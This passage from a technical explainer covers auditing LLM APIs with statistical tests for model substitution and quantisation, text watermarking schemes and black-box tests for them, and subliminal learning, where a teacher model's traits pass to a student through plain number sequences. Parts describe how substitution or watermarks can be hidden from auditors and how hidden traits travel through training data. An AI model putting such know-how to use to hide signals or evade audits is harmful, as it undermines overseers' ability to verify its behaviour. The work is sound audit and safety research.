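MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the expected value, and the test averages the result over the prompts. The first two terms measure similarity within each source and the third measures similarity between them. If both sources have the same distribution, all three expected values are equal and the MMD is zero.

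Gao and colleagues recommend the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the answers are a single word, and the reference model says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the API says each half of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two API answers with probability 0.5, and one of each with probability 0.5. The MMD is

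0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

The MMD estimated from finite samples will rarely be exactly zero, even for a faithful API, so the auditor needs a p-value. A permutation test provides one without a formula for the null distribution. The auditor pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD, repeating this many times. If the API is faithful, the labels "reference" and "API" are interchangeable, so the real split is equivalent to a random one. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one, so 12 out of 1,000 would give 0.012. An auditor who can collect more reference answers can instead repeatedly draw both samples from the reference model, which may give more power.

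With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models, but power varied widely. The test always detected 8-bit quantisation in Llama-3 70B, but its power was only 8% for Llama-3.1 8B and 6% for Gemma-2 9B, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned for one pass over 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half of the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

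In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues also audited 31 live endpoints (a provider's service for one model), at less than a dollar each. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and offered Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Since a provider could reasonably use either 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed significantly from those of both versions. Eleven of the 31 failed, when fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

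These results describe services as they ran in 2024. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation and still passed every test, so a pass does not rule out quantisation.

### Why a more general kernel can do worse

The Hamming kernel cannot distinguish some pairs of distributions. Its MMD equals the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two sources' probabilities for that token at that position, so it compares only the marginal distribution at each position. Suppose one model answers "New York" and "Los Angeles" half the time each, while a broken copy answers "New York", "New Angeles", "Los York" and "Los Angeles" a quarter of the time each. Both models start with "New" half the time and end with "York" half the time, so the MMD is zero and the test cannot distinguish them, however many samples it uses.

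A *universal* kernel avoids this problem because its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The simplest universal kernel scores 1 if two answers match completely and 0 otherwise. Given enough data, it would detect the broken copy and any other difference between the distributions.

Long answers almost never match completely. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over a million texts per prompt. Ten answers from each side give 190 pairs per prompt, or 4,750 pairs over 25 prompts, so only about one audit in 200 would contain a match. In the rest, the estimated MMD is zero whether or not the API is faithful. The Hamming kernel counts every shared token, even when the full answers differ, so it can detect a difference from the same answers.

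Gao and colleagues found that the Hamming kernel needed the fewest samples to detect nearly every kind of change and lost the least power as answers grew longer. The exception was the tiny difference between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. With enough samples, other tests detected it every time, while the Hamming test's power rose only slowly.

### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a provider could recognise an audit that does this and treat it differently from ordinary traffic. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. They take 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and, for each prompt, collect one API answer and 100 reference answers.

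The test turns every answer into a single score. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made of obvious words scores low and a surprising one scores high. The API answer's *randomised rank* is its place among the m reference answers:

r = (number with a lower score + U × number with an equal score) / m,

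where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 of 100 reference answers score lower and three score the same, r falls somewhere between 0.62 and 0.65.

If the API serves the reference model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. The ranks are then uniform between 0 and 1, apart from a small error because m is finite. This is the probability integral transform again, using a sample instead of a formula and the same random tie-breaking that made a biased coin's tosses uniform. The auditor can therefore check fidelity to a distribution that is far from uniform by testing whether the ranks are uniform. Because the ranks should be uniform for every prompt, the auditor can combine 100 unrelated prompts in one test.

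For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the n ranks from r₁ to rₙ and compares them with n evenly spaced values:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

An API fails at the 5% level if ω² is above about 0.46. Suppose the API runs at too low a temperature, so its answers are too predictable and the 100 ranks spread evenly from 0 to 0.88 instead of from 0 to 1. Then ω² is 0.48, and the API narrowly fails.

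Uniform ranks do not prove fidelity, because the score reduces a whole answer to one number. A different model would also pass if its answers were exactly as typical under the reference model as the reference model's own answers.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of API answers that came from an altered model and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test that rejected at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. Both tests used 100 API answers.

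| Change to the model | Rank-based test | MMD with Hamming kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma-2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit Gemma-2 9B | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 8-bit Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 8-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Hidden prompts that remove safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank-based test is clearly better at detecting hidden prompts, and it also did best when a completely different model replaced the advertised one. Neither test detects 8-bit quantisation well.

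On live services, the rank-based test rejected Llama-3.2 3B in 96% of trials at the provider Nebius and in 99% at Novita. It rejected Gemma-2 9B at Nebius in 31% of trials, below the 50% that Zhu and colleagues required before calling a deviation significant. For Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, MMD rejected in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Zhu and colleagues compared answers character by character, so the missing space shifted every later character. After they put the space back, MMD rejected in 21% of trials.

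The MMD test correctly detected a difference between the two sets of strings, but the difference was a missing space, which a customer who suspects a cheaper model would not care about.

### Honest providers that fail

Such harmless differences are common. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of two models, with the software set to always pick the most probable token. In theory this removes all randomness, but the services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. Different hardware and software round numbers differently, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one is picked, and therefore the rest of the answer.

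Cai and colleagues warn that differences in inference software, the programs that run a model, can produce false results in Model Equality Testing. They also found that the test had less than 20% power to detect 8-bit versions of smaller models, and usually close to 5%. Gao and colleagues reported similarly low power for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, but 79% for Llama-3 8B.

Benchmark scores often fail to reveal quantisation too. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, against 78.2% for the original. Some customers may reasonably not mind a difference that small, but the 8-bit version of the smaller Llama-3 8B scored 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems, against 20.4% for the original.

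An auditor therefore has to decide before testing which differences are acceptable. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) list 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use, with different temperatures, penalties for repeated words, default system prompts and levels of precision. The null hypothesis is that the API uses one of them. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% under every configuration, the auditor calculates the threshold for each one and uses the highest.

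This recalibration protects honest providers but greatly reduces the tests' statistical power. Mei and colleagues recalibrated adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests in this way. With 200 short API answers, neither test could detect a substitute model that wrote 10% of the answers.

Honest settings shift the scores of all the answers together, so their own test first removes this shift. For each answer, it sums the tokens' surprisal (negative log-probability) under the advertised model, subtracts the total expected at a given temperature and divides by the standard deviation. It then finds the single temperature that centres these scores on zero across the batch, and counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average of 0.3 in 200 honest answers would score that high. Real configurations produce more, so the alarm threshold for this count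 had to be between five and eight.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints they had reason to consider honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The test almost never detected one deployment of the previous release of the same model when the answers were long. The results depend heavily on which configurations are listed as honest. Without the repetition penalties on that list, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. The list also includes quantised versions, so a customer who objects to quantisation would need a different list.

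### How partial substitution hides a model

Suppose a provider answers a share q of requests with a substitute model R and the rest with the advertised model P. The outputs then follow

Q = (1 − q)P + qR,

which differs from the target by

Q − P = q(R − P).

Sending only a fraction q of requests to a substitute model multiplies every difference in probability by q. If the advertised model answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time and the substitute 70% of the time, full substitution raises the share of "yes" answers from 0.50 to 0.70, but substitution in 10% of requests raises it only to 0.52. The random error in a share measured from n requests is about 0.5/√n, so the number of requests needed to detect the substitution grows as 1/q². For 80% power at the 5% level, a one-sided test needs about 40 requests when q is 1, about 3,900 when q is 0.1 and about 390,000 when q is 0.01.

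The same rule holds for MMD. It adds up squared differences, so 10% substitution produces only 1% of the MMD that full substitution does, while the random error in the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n. In Cai and colleagues' tests on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, no better than chance, when 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Restoring the power it has against full substitution would take about 25 times as many answers. By the same arithmetic, detecting a fault that affects 16% of requests, as Anthropic's did at its peak, takes about 39 times as many answers as detecting one that affects them all.

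The cost is much lower if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the advertised model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call these answers tells. If a share t of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − qt)ⁿ, and

n = ln(1/δ) / (qt)

requests are enough to keep the chance of missing the substitute below δ. With t = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is 60 requests when q is 0.1 and 600 when q is 0.01. The number now grows as 1/q instead of 1/q². But the tells must be extremely rare in the real model's answers. If the auditor raises the alarm at the first tell in 600 requests, keeping false alarms below 5% requires that the advertised model produce fewer than about one tell in 12,000 answers.

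The IRIS system finds tells by requesting random digits, coin tosses and similar strings. The biases that make language models poor random number generators also make them easy to recognise. Across 17 commercial and open models, IRIS could reliably detect partial substitution from requests for eight random digits. It needed about 64 requests when the substituted share was 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Doubling the share halves the number of requests, as the formula for tells predicts. When two sources differed only in temperature, the number of requests needed again scaled as 1/q².

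Those figures come from ranking honest batches against mixed ones. A stricter version with a fixed limit on false alarms used 80 requests and detected a 30% share with 85% average power. That average covers 218 of the 272 model pairs. The other 54 were too hard to tell apart, many because the models were closely related.

A method this sensitive also detects changes other than model substitution. IRIS compared providers that offered the same open-weight model and found a detectable difference in 14 of 15 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute these differences to quantisation and low-level software, so a difference detected this way is not evidence that a provider swapped the model.

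### Unofficial resellers

The strongest evidence of outright model substitution concerns unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. They found these services in the code of 187 research papers. They audited eight models at each of three resellers, using a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and looks for the known model whose answers match most closely.

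Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the resellers, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model, and that error rate would explain about one of the 11 mismatches. Cost-cutting doesn't explain all of the rest, because in two cases the closest match was a larger and more expensive model from the same developer, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. A reseller has little reason to make that swap on purpose.

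In the same trial, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected 4.7% of honest samples and missed 18.7% of substitutions. Whether a live endpoint passed also depended on the prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the test found no difference between the official API and any of the three resellers on competition mathematics problems, and the fingerprints also matched. But accuracy on a medical exam was 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each reseller, for reasons Zhang and colleagues could not establish. A customer who wants medical answers should therefore test the API with medical questions.

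### Detecting changes in closed models

An auditor can't make a reference copy of a closed model, because only the developer has the weights. The auditor can still compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones. This shows whether the model has changed, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

Chauvin and colleagues made such monitoring cheap by choosing prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability. At temperature 0, the software should always pick the more probable token. If the two are tied, rounding and other small variations in the computation determine which one it picks, and the answer varies from call to call. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the answer is always the same. On an ordinary prompt, the leading token is far enough ahead that a small change has no visible effect.

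An auditor can find these prompts without access to the model's internals by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They recorded 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and later compared new answers with that reference.

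In live monitoring, they collected only three new answers per prompt each day. When two answers are equally likely, all three draws match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. They therefore averaged over up to five prompts and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, eight of 53 endpoints changed. A public changelog confirmed that in one case, Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. Hourly checks would cost an average of about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

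In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change that few users would notice. An alarm is therefore a reason for customers to investigate, for example by rerunning their own quality tests, but it does not by itself mean that the service has become worse.

### Checks that need the provider's help

Verification is much easier if the provider returns the probability of each token along with the text. An auditor with a reference copy of the model can then compare the provider's probabilities with the copy's, instead of looking for differences in sampled text. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method and found it sensitive even to quantisation, although hardware and software differences also shift the probabilities a little. Many providers return few or none of these probabilities, and the method doesn't work for closed models because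 auditors have no reference copy.

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program and model weights it is running. Checking this proof doesn't require sampling the model's outputs, so occasional substitution is as easy to rule out as frequent substitution. In a test with Llama-3 8B and 64 simultaneous requests, using the environment reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. The provider has to install suitable hardware and agree to the checks, and the customer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

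## Watermarked text that is faithful one output at a time

An API's answers can also differ from the advertised model's because the provider has watermarked them. A *watermark* is a pattern in a model's choice of words that anyone with a secret key can detect and that people without the key should not notice. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes it as a correlation between the key and the text, which the provider creates by changing how the software draws each token.

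Some watermarks shift the probabilities of words, and a fidelity test with enough data will detect the shift. Others leave the distribution of any single answer unchanged, but an auditor who sends the same prompt many times gets a set of answers that the original model would almost never produce.

### Shifting the probabilities of words

In the *red-green* scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a program combines the key with the preceding token and uses the result to colour part of the vocabulary green and the rest red. It then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the green tokens had a combined probability of g, they now have

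g e^δ / (g e^δ + 1 − g).

With g = 0.5 and δ = 2, this is 0.88. A text of 200 such tokens would contain about 176 green ones, while ordinary text would contain 100, give or take 7. The key holder can recolour the vocabulary at each position, count the green tokens and recognise the text with near certainty. The watermark is weaker in real text, because at many positions one token has almost all of the probability and the extra weight changes little.

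The watermark changes the distribution of outputs even for someone who lacks the key and can't tell which tokens are green. Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and each word is equally likely to be green or red. With δ = 2, the more likely word's probability becomes 0.985 if only that word is green and 0.549 if only the other one is. Averaged over all four colourings, its probability is 0.83 instead of 0.9. A large enough fidelity test would therefore detect the change even if the provider drew a fresh key for every answer, and the kernel test that Gao and colleagues used on APIs can flag this kind of watermark.

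### Keeping the distribution of each answer

Any sampler needs random numbers to turn probabilities into words. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) leave the model's probabilities unchanged and use the random numbers as the key. The provider draws a long list of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps it. Suppose the model chooses between two words and gives the first probability p. The program picks the first word if the next number on the list is at most p, and the second otherwise. A uniform number is at most p with probability p, so the customer gets the first word with exactly the probability the model gave it.

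The key holder can recognise the text because low numbers go with the first word and high numbers with the second. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, give a simple score for this. For a number u on the list, the score is ln(1/u) if the text has the first word and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it has the second. In text that has nothing to do with the list, the average score is 1. In marked text it is

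1 + H ln 2,

where H is the Shannon entropy of the choice in bits. After 100 even choices, marked text scores about 169, and unrelated text scores 100, give or take 10.

If the model is certain of the next word, H is zero and the word carries no mark. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every scheme that preserves the distribution. In their experiments, 35 tokens were enough to detect the mark in text from two base models. Responses from Alpaca-7B, which had further training to follow instructions, had a median length of around 100 tokens, but the mark was detectable in only about a quarter of them. Such training makes text more predictable, as it did with random numbers.

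Kuditipudi and colleagues call their scheme *distortion-free* because, averaged over all the lists the provider might have drawn, each text is exactly as likely as it is under the original model. But the provider draws only one list, and once that list is fixed, the same prompt always produces the same text. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) states more generally that schemes of this kind do not distort the distribution on average over keys, but do distort it under any particular key.

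Many answers to one prompt are then like a single coin toss recorded ten times. Each answer has the correct marginal distribution, but the joint distribution is wrong. Red-green watermarks only shift the probabilities, which changes each answer's distribution but still gives varied answers under a fixed key. *Mark My Words* (2023) notes that the answers vary because the program makes a fresh random draw after the shift.

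### Counting distinct answers

To avoid sending every customer the same text, Kuditipudi and colleagues start each answer at a random place in the list and go back to the beginning when they reach the end. A list of k numbers has k starting places, so a prompt can have at most k different answers. One query misses a given starting place with probability 1 − 1/k, and n queries all miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. If every starting place gives a different text, the expected number of distinct answers is

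k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

For k = 256 and n = 1,000, the probability of missing a given place is 0.02, and the expected number of distinct answers is 256 × 0.98 = 251. An unmarked model that writes long enough answers to an open-ended prompt would give close to 1,000.

| Queries | Unmarked model | k = 256 | k = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 83 | 98 |
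| 1,000 | 1,000 | 251 | 791 |

With k = 256, the first repeat appears after about 20 answers on average, and an auditor who sends the prompt ten times sees one only about 16% of the time. An audit that sends each prompt once, like the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues, cannot check for repeats.

A repeated output is evidence of a watermark only if the unmarked model would not have repeated itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same password in 18 of 50 responses, months before Anthropic announced its watermark. The auditor therefore needs a prompt that the unmarked model would answer in many different ways, such as a request for a story.

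The repeats also affect people who use the answers in bulk. Suppose a researcher sends one prompt 1,000 times to estimate how often a model recommends a certain treatment. With k = 256, the estimate is about as precise as one from 204 independent answers, and more queries could never make it more precise than one from 256 independent answers. A standard margin of error, which treats all 1,000 answers as independent, would be less than half as wide as it should be.

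A longer list delays the repeats but makes detection slower, because the detector compares the text with every stretch of the list. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that for T answers of m tokens each, the list has to be much longer than mT² to keep the whole set close to the original distribution. With 50-token answers, mT² is 50 million for 1,000 answers and 50 trillion for a million.

Other schemes have no list and compute each random number from the key and the last few tokens, so the same few tokens always give the same random number. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) identifies this repetition as the reason such schemes lose their guarantee over many outputs. Bias can appear even within one answer. Kuditipudi and colleagues saw clearly noticeable bias with prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies", where similar contexts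 keep recurring. Some schemes therefore keep a record, or *cache*, of the contexts that have already occurred. When one recurs, the program skips the watermark and samples normally.

### Tests for marks without the key

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for each of these three families. The tests need only prompts and answers, not the key, the model's probabilities or an unwatermarked copy of the model.

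One test for schemes with a fixed list is to request 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long, and check whether the number of distinct continuations keeps growing with the number of queries.

In the test for red-green schemes, the model completes a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The prompts vary the start of the sentence and, separately, a repeated digit at its end, with 100 answers collected for each combination. A fruit's colour depends only on the last few tokens, so in a watermarked model, changing the digit can turn a fruit from red to green and make the model choose it more often, whatever the start of the sentence. A permutation test checks whether the model's choices depend on the digit more than chance would explain.

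The test for schemes with a cache has the model repeat an unusual string and then choose between two fruits. After the first request, the context is in the cache, so the answers reflect the model's probabilities without the watermark. The test collects 75 such answers, then 75 more with the cache cleared before each, and compares how often the model picks each fruit in the two sets. In one scheme, the watermark fully determines the choice when the cache is cleared, so a fruit that the model would otherwise pick half the time comes up either always or never.

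Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven variants of these schemes. Their full results cover seven open models, although they give the number as five in the introduction. The costs below are based on OpenAI's GPT-4o prices from November 2024.

| Family | Queries | Cost | Detection rate at the 5% level | False alarms on unmarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 8,100 to 9,000 | $2.43 | At least 94% in 48 of 56 cases | 0 to 5% |
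| Fixed list | 1,000 | $0.28 | 100% | 0 to 10% |
| Cache | 150 | $0.10 | 56% to 100% | 1% to 10% |

The red-green test has a reported detection rate of zero in five of the 56 combinations of model and setting. Three of these involve Yi1.5-9B and are probably misprints, since the reported rate at the stricter 1% level is 100%. The other two, both with Qwen2-7B, look like real failures because their median p-values are 0.12 and 0.18.

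The p-values of the fixed-list test aren't literal probabilities, because the test compares successive values of a running count, which are far from independent. The median was 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ for Mistral 7B with a list of 256 numbers. For unmarked models it was usually 0.938, where a well-calibrated test would give about 0.5. The count itself is better evidence. Gloaguen and colleagues used it to estimate the length of the list, getting between 256 and 259 for a true length of 256, and between 1,831 and 2,107 for a true length of 2,048.

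A provider can make the repeats harder to find by ignoring the key on a few random tokens. If it ignores the key on 5% of tokens, only about 8% of 50-token answers follow the list on every token. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, this hid a list of 2,048 numbers from the test (p = 0.65), but not a list of 256.

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermark. The smallest of the nine p-values was 0.135. Those models are now several generations old, and even at the time the result did not rule out a watermark from a family the tests didn't cover.

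### Undetectability over many answers

Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a watermark *undetectable* if no efficient observer without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even when the observer can query both and choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers. For every efficient program D that outputs 0 or 1,

|P(D outputs 1 with the original) − P(D outputs 1 with the marked model)| ≤ negl(λ),

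where λ is the length of the key in bits and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 over any power of λ. This is the same kind of guarantee as Yao's theorem gives for pseudorandom generators that resist every next-bit predictor.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, points out that the number of queries need not be known in advance. It also notes that no scheme can meet the standard against observers with unlimited computing power, who could, for instance, try every key. According to the survey, an undetectable mark cannot lower quality by any measure that a program can compute efficiently, because the measure would then reveal the mark.

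The simplest construction uses a keyed function that maps a text to b random-looking bits. The provider draws whole answers from the model until the function returns all zeros, and the detector applies the same function to check for them. With b = 10, the provider generates an average of 1,024 drafts per marked answer, and one unmarked text in 1,024 triggers a false alarm.

The main construction generates each answer in a single pass. It begins with ordinary random sampling and adds up the surprisal of the tokens until the total reaches λ bits. These opening tokens then serve as the answer's label. After that, the program computes each random number from the key, the label and the position, and uses it to pick the next token as Kuditipudi and colleagues do. An opening with 128 bits of surprisal has a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so two answers almost never share a label, and the random numbers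 are almost never reused. An answer that ends before the total reaches λ carries no mark, so an observer who repeatedly asks for a single digit gets only ordinary samples.

The proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence is unproven, as is that of secure pseudorandom generators. The scheme makes no assumption about the model or the prompts.

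Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of text. Christ and colleagues treat each token as about 17 binary choices, and their detector flags a text when its score exceeds the expected value by λ√L, where L is the number of binary choices. If the text has 2 bits of entropy per token and λ is 128, the average score reaches this threshold only after about 145,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. However, the threshold is there to prevent false alarms and doesn't help hide the mark, so a provider could lower it. At 7√L, or seven standard deviations above the expected score, about 430 tokens would be enough, plus about 64 for the opening. The detector also has to try every possible opening, and changing a single word in the real one destroys the mark.

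Christ and colleagues ran no experiments on their scheme, and Gloaguen and colleagues considered it too slow for practical use. Gloaguen and colleagues instead tested a simpler scheme that applies the mark only where the last few tokens had enough surprisal. As they raised the required surprisal, the provider's detector lost power, and their own test, which works without the key, lost power faster.

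Later schemes aim for the same standard without some of the drawbacks of earlier ones. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) presents an undetectable mark that survives changes to a constant fraction of the text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses separate keys to create and detect the mark, so a provider can publish the detection key. To anyone without that key, the output looks like ordinary text, provided that every stretch of a certain length has enough entropy. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) again guarantees undetectability against observers who adapt their prompts.

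The construction in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) depends instead on the assumption that no efficient program can learn a certain kind of hidden rule from random examples when a third of the answers are wrong. For each string of bits, the rule's answer is whether the number of ones at a few secret positions is odd.

### Watermarks in use in 2026

European law has made text watermarks common. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, requires AI companies to make generated content identifiable by machine. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The accompanying voluntary code, dated 10 June (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), includes commitments on marking text.

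ASCII.jp's *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026), a Japanese article, gives the state of deployment in October:

| Company | Text that carries a mark |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini on the web and in apps since 2024, and through the API |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models in all products, worldwide |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and API output if the customer turns the mark on |

Some older Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.6, did not yet have the watermark.

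*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a tournament. The method draws candidate tokens from the model, pairs them up and scores each one 0 or 1 with a keyed function. The higher-scoring token in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the next round uses a new function. The experiments generally used 30 rounds.

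If the model considers two words, A and B, equally likely and the key gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, A wins a round unless both candidates are B, so its probability of winning is 75%. If the scores are reversed, A's probability is 25%, so its average over keys is exactly 50%. Averaging over keys preserves any starting probabilities, but only with two candidates per match. With three, a word of probability 0.9 would come up 88% of the time.

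Dathathri and colleagues distinguish schemes that preserve the distribution of a single token, of one whole answer, or of many answers together. In their experiments, they preserved the distribution of one whole answer. This reduces the variety between answers, but they found that stronger guarantees can make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation. In a live experiment on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, they found no loss of quality. This is good evidence about individual answers, but users who rate one response at a time are unlikely to notice that the responses to a prompt have become more alike.

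The tournament's scores depend on the key and the previous four tokens, so in a given context the mark always favours the same words. Gloaguen and colleagues' red-green test can detect this bias. On the open model Gemma-7B with SynthID-Text, it gave a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs when they matched the context length exactly. They found no mark in the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was consistent with Google's statements at the time, and did not test the marked web version. The Gemma result shows that an outsider who can send thousands of prompts can sometimes detect a watermark. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* describes the patterns of today's systems as impossible for an outsider to spot, which may be true for someone reading a single text.

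OpenAI's textGrain also aims to preserve the original probabilities. According to ASCII.jp, it uses the key to sort the candidate words into groups, prepares several sets of group probabilities that each favour a different group, and then uses the key to choose a set. For example, if two groups each have a probability of 50%, one set could give them 80% and 20% and another 20% and 80%, which average to the original. Whether many answers to one prompt also match the original probabilities depends on how often the same set is chosen again in the same context.

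### Who should be able to see the mark

Providers want a mark that doesn't change the quality or appearance of the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the method has no practical effect on quality or content, and that readers won't be able to tell marked text from unmarked text. A provider also has a reason to hide the mark from people who query the model, because customers may switch to a competitor that doesn't watermark its text.

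Auditors and users may want to know when text is watermarked. Gao and colleagues count an undisclosed watermark among the changes that make an API different from the model a customer expects. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on that text.

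The strength of that signature depends on how many words the model chose. According to Android Authority, Anthropic says that proofread text carries the mark only in the corrections, and that factual passages and code carry less of it because they leave little choice of words. In a translation, by contrast, the model picks every word. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*, OpenAI acknowledges that a mark can't show how much human judgement or editing went into a text.

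Most people have no way to check text for a watermark. As of October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their text detectors only to selected groups, such as approved researchers, and Google's public detector did not cover text. OpenAI reports that, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, textGrain's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages.

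Providers could satisfy auditors without lowering the quality of their text. Christ and colleagues point out that a provider may publish the secret key. Anyone could then detect the watermark, but the text would remain as good as before by any measure that does not depend on the key.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* proposes a mark too weak for even the key holder to detect in a single text, but strong enough for them to estimate what share of a large collection carries it. Suppose a mark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 52%. A 200-token text would then have on average four extra green tokens, well within the normal variation of about seven. Over 10,000 such texts, the variation largely averages out, and the key holder could estimate the marked share with a standard error of about two percentage points.

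## Number sequences that pass on a model's traits

Unlike a watermark, some patterns in a language model's output are not put there on purpose. A model trained on another model's output can pick up preferences that are never mentioned in it, even if the output is only numbers. *Subliminal Learning*, a July 2025 preprint by Cloud, Le and colleagues, reported this effect, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. A model with the same starting weights can absorb the pattern through training, but the pattern is of little use to a human reader or an unrelated model.

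### The experiment

Cloud and colleagues give a *teacher* model a system prompt that tells it to love owls, then have it continue short lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers then fine-tune a *student*, a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on the remaining numbers and ask for its favourite animal in many different ways.

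Researchers compare the student with the original model and with a second student trained on numbers the original model wrote without a system prompt. The second comparison controls for the possibility that fine-tuning on numbers could by itself change how a model talks about animals. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

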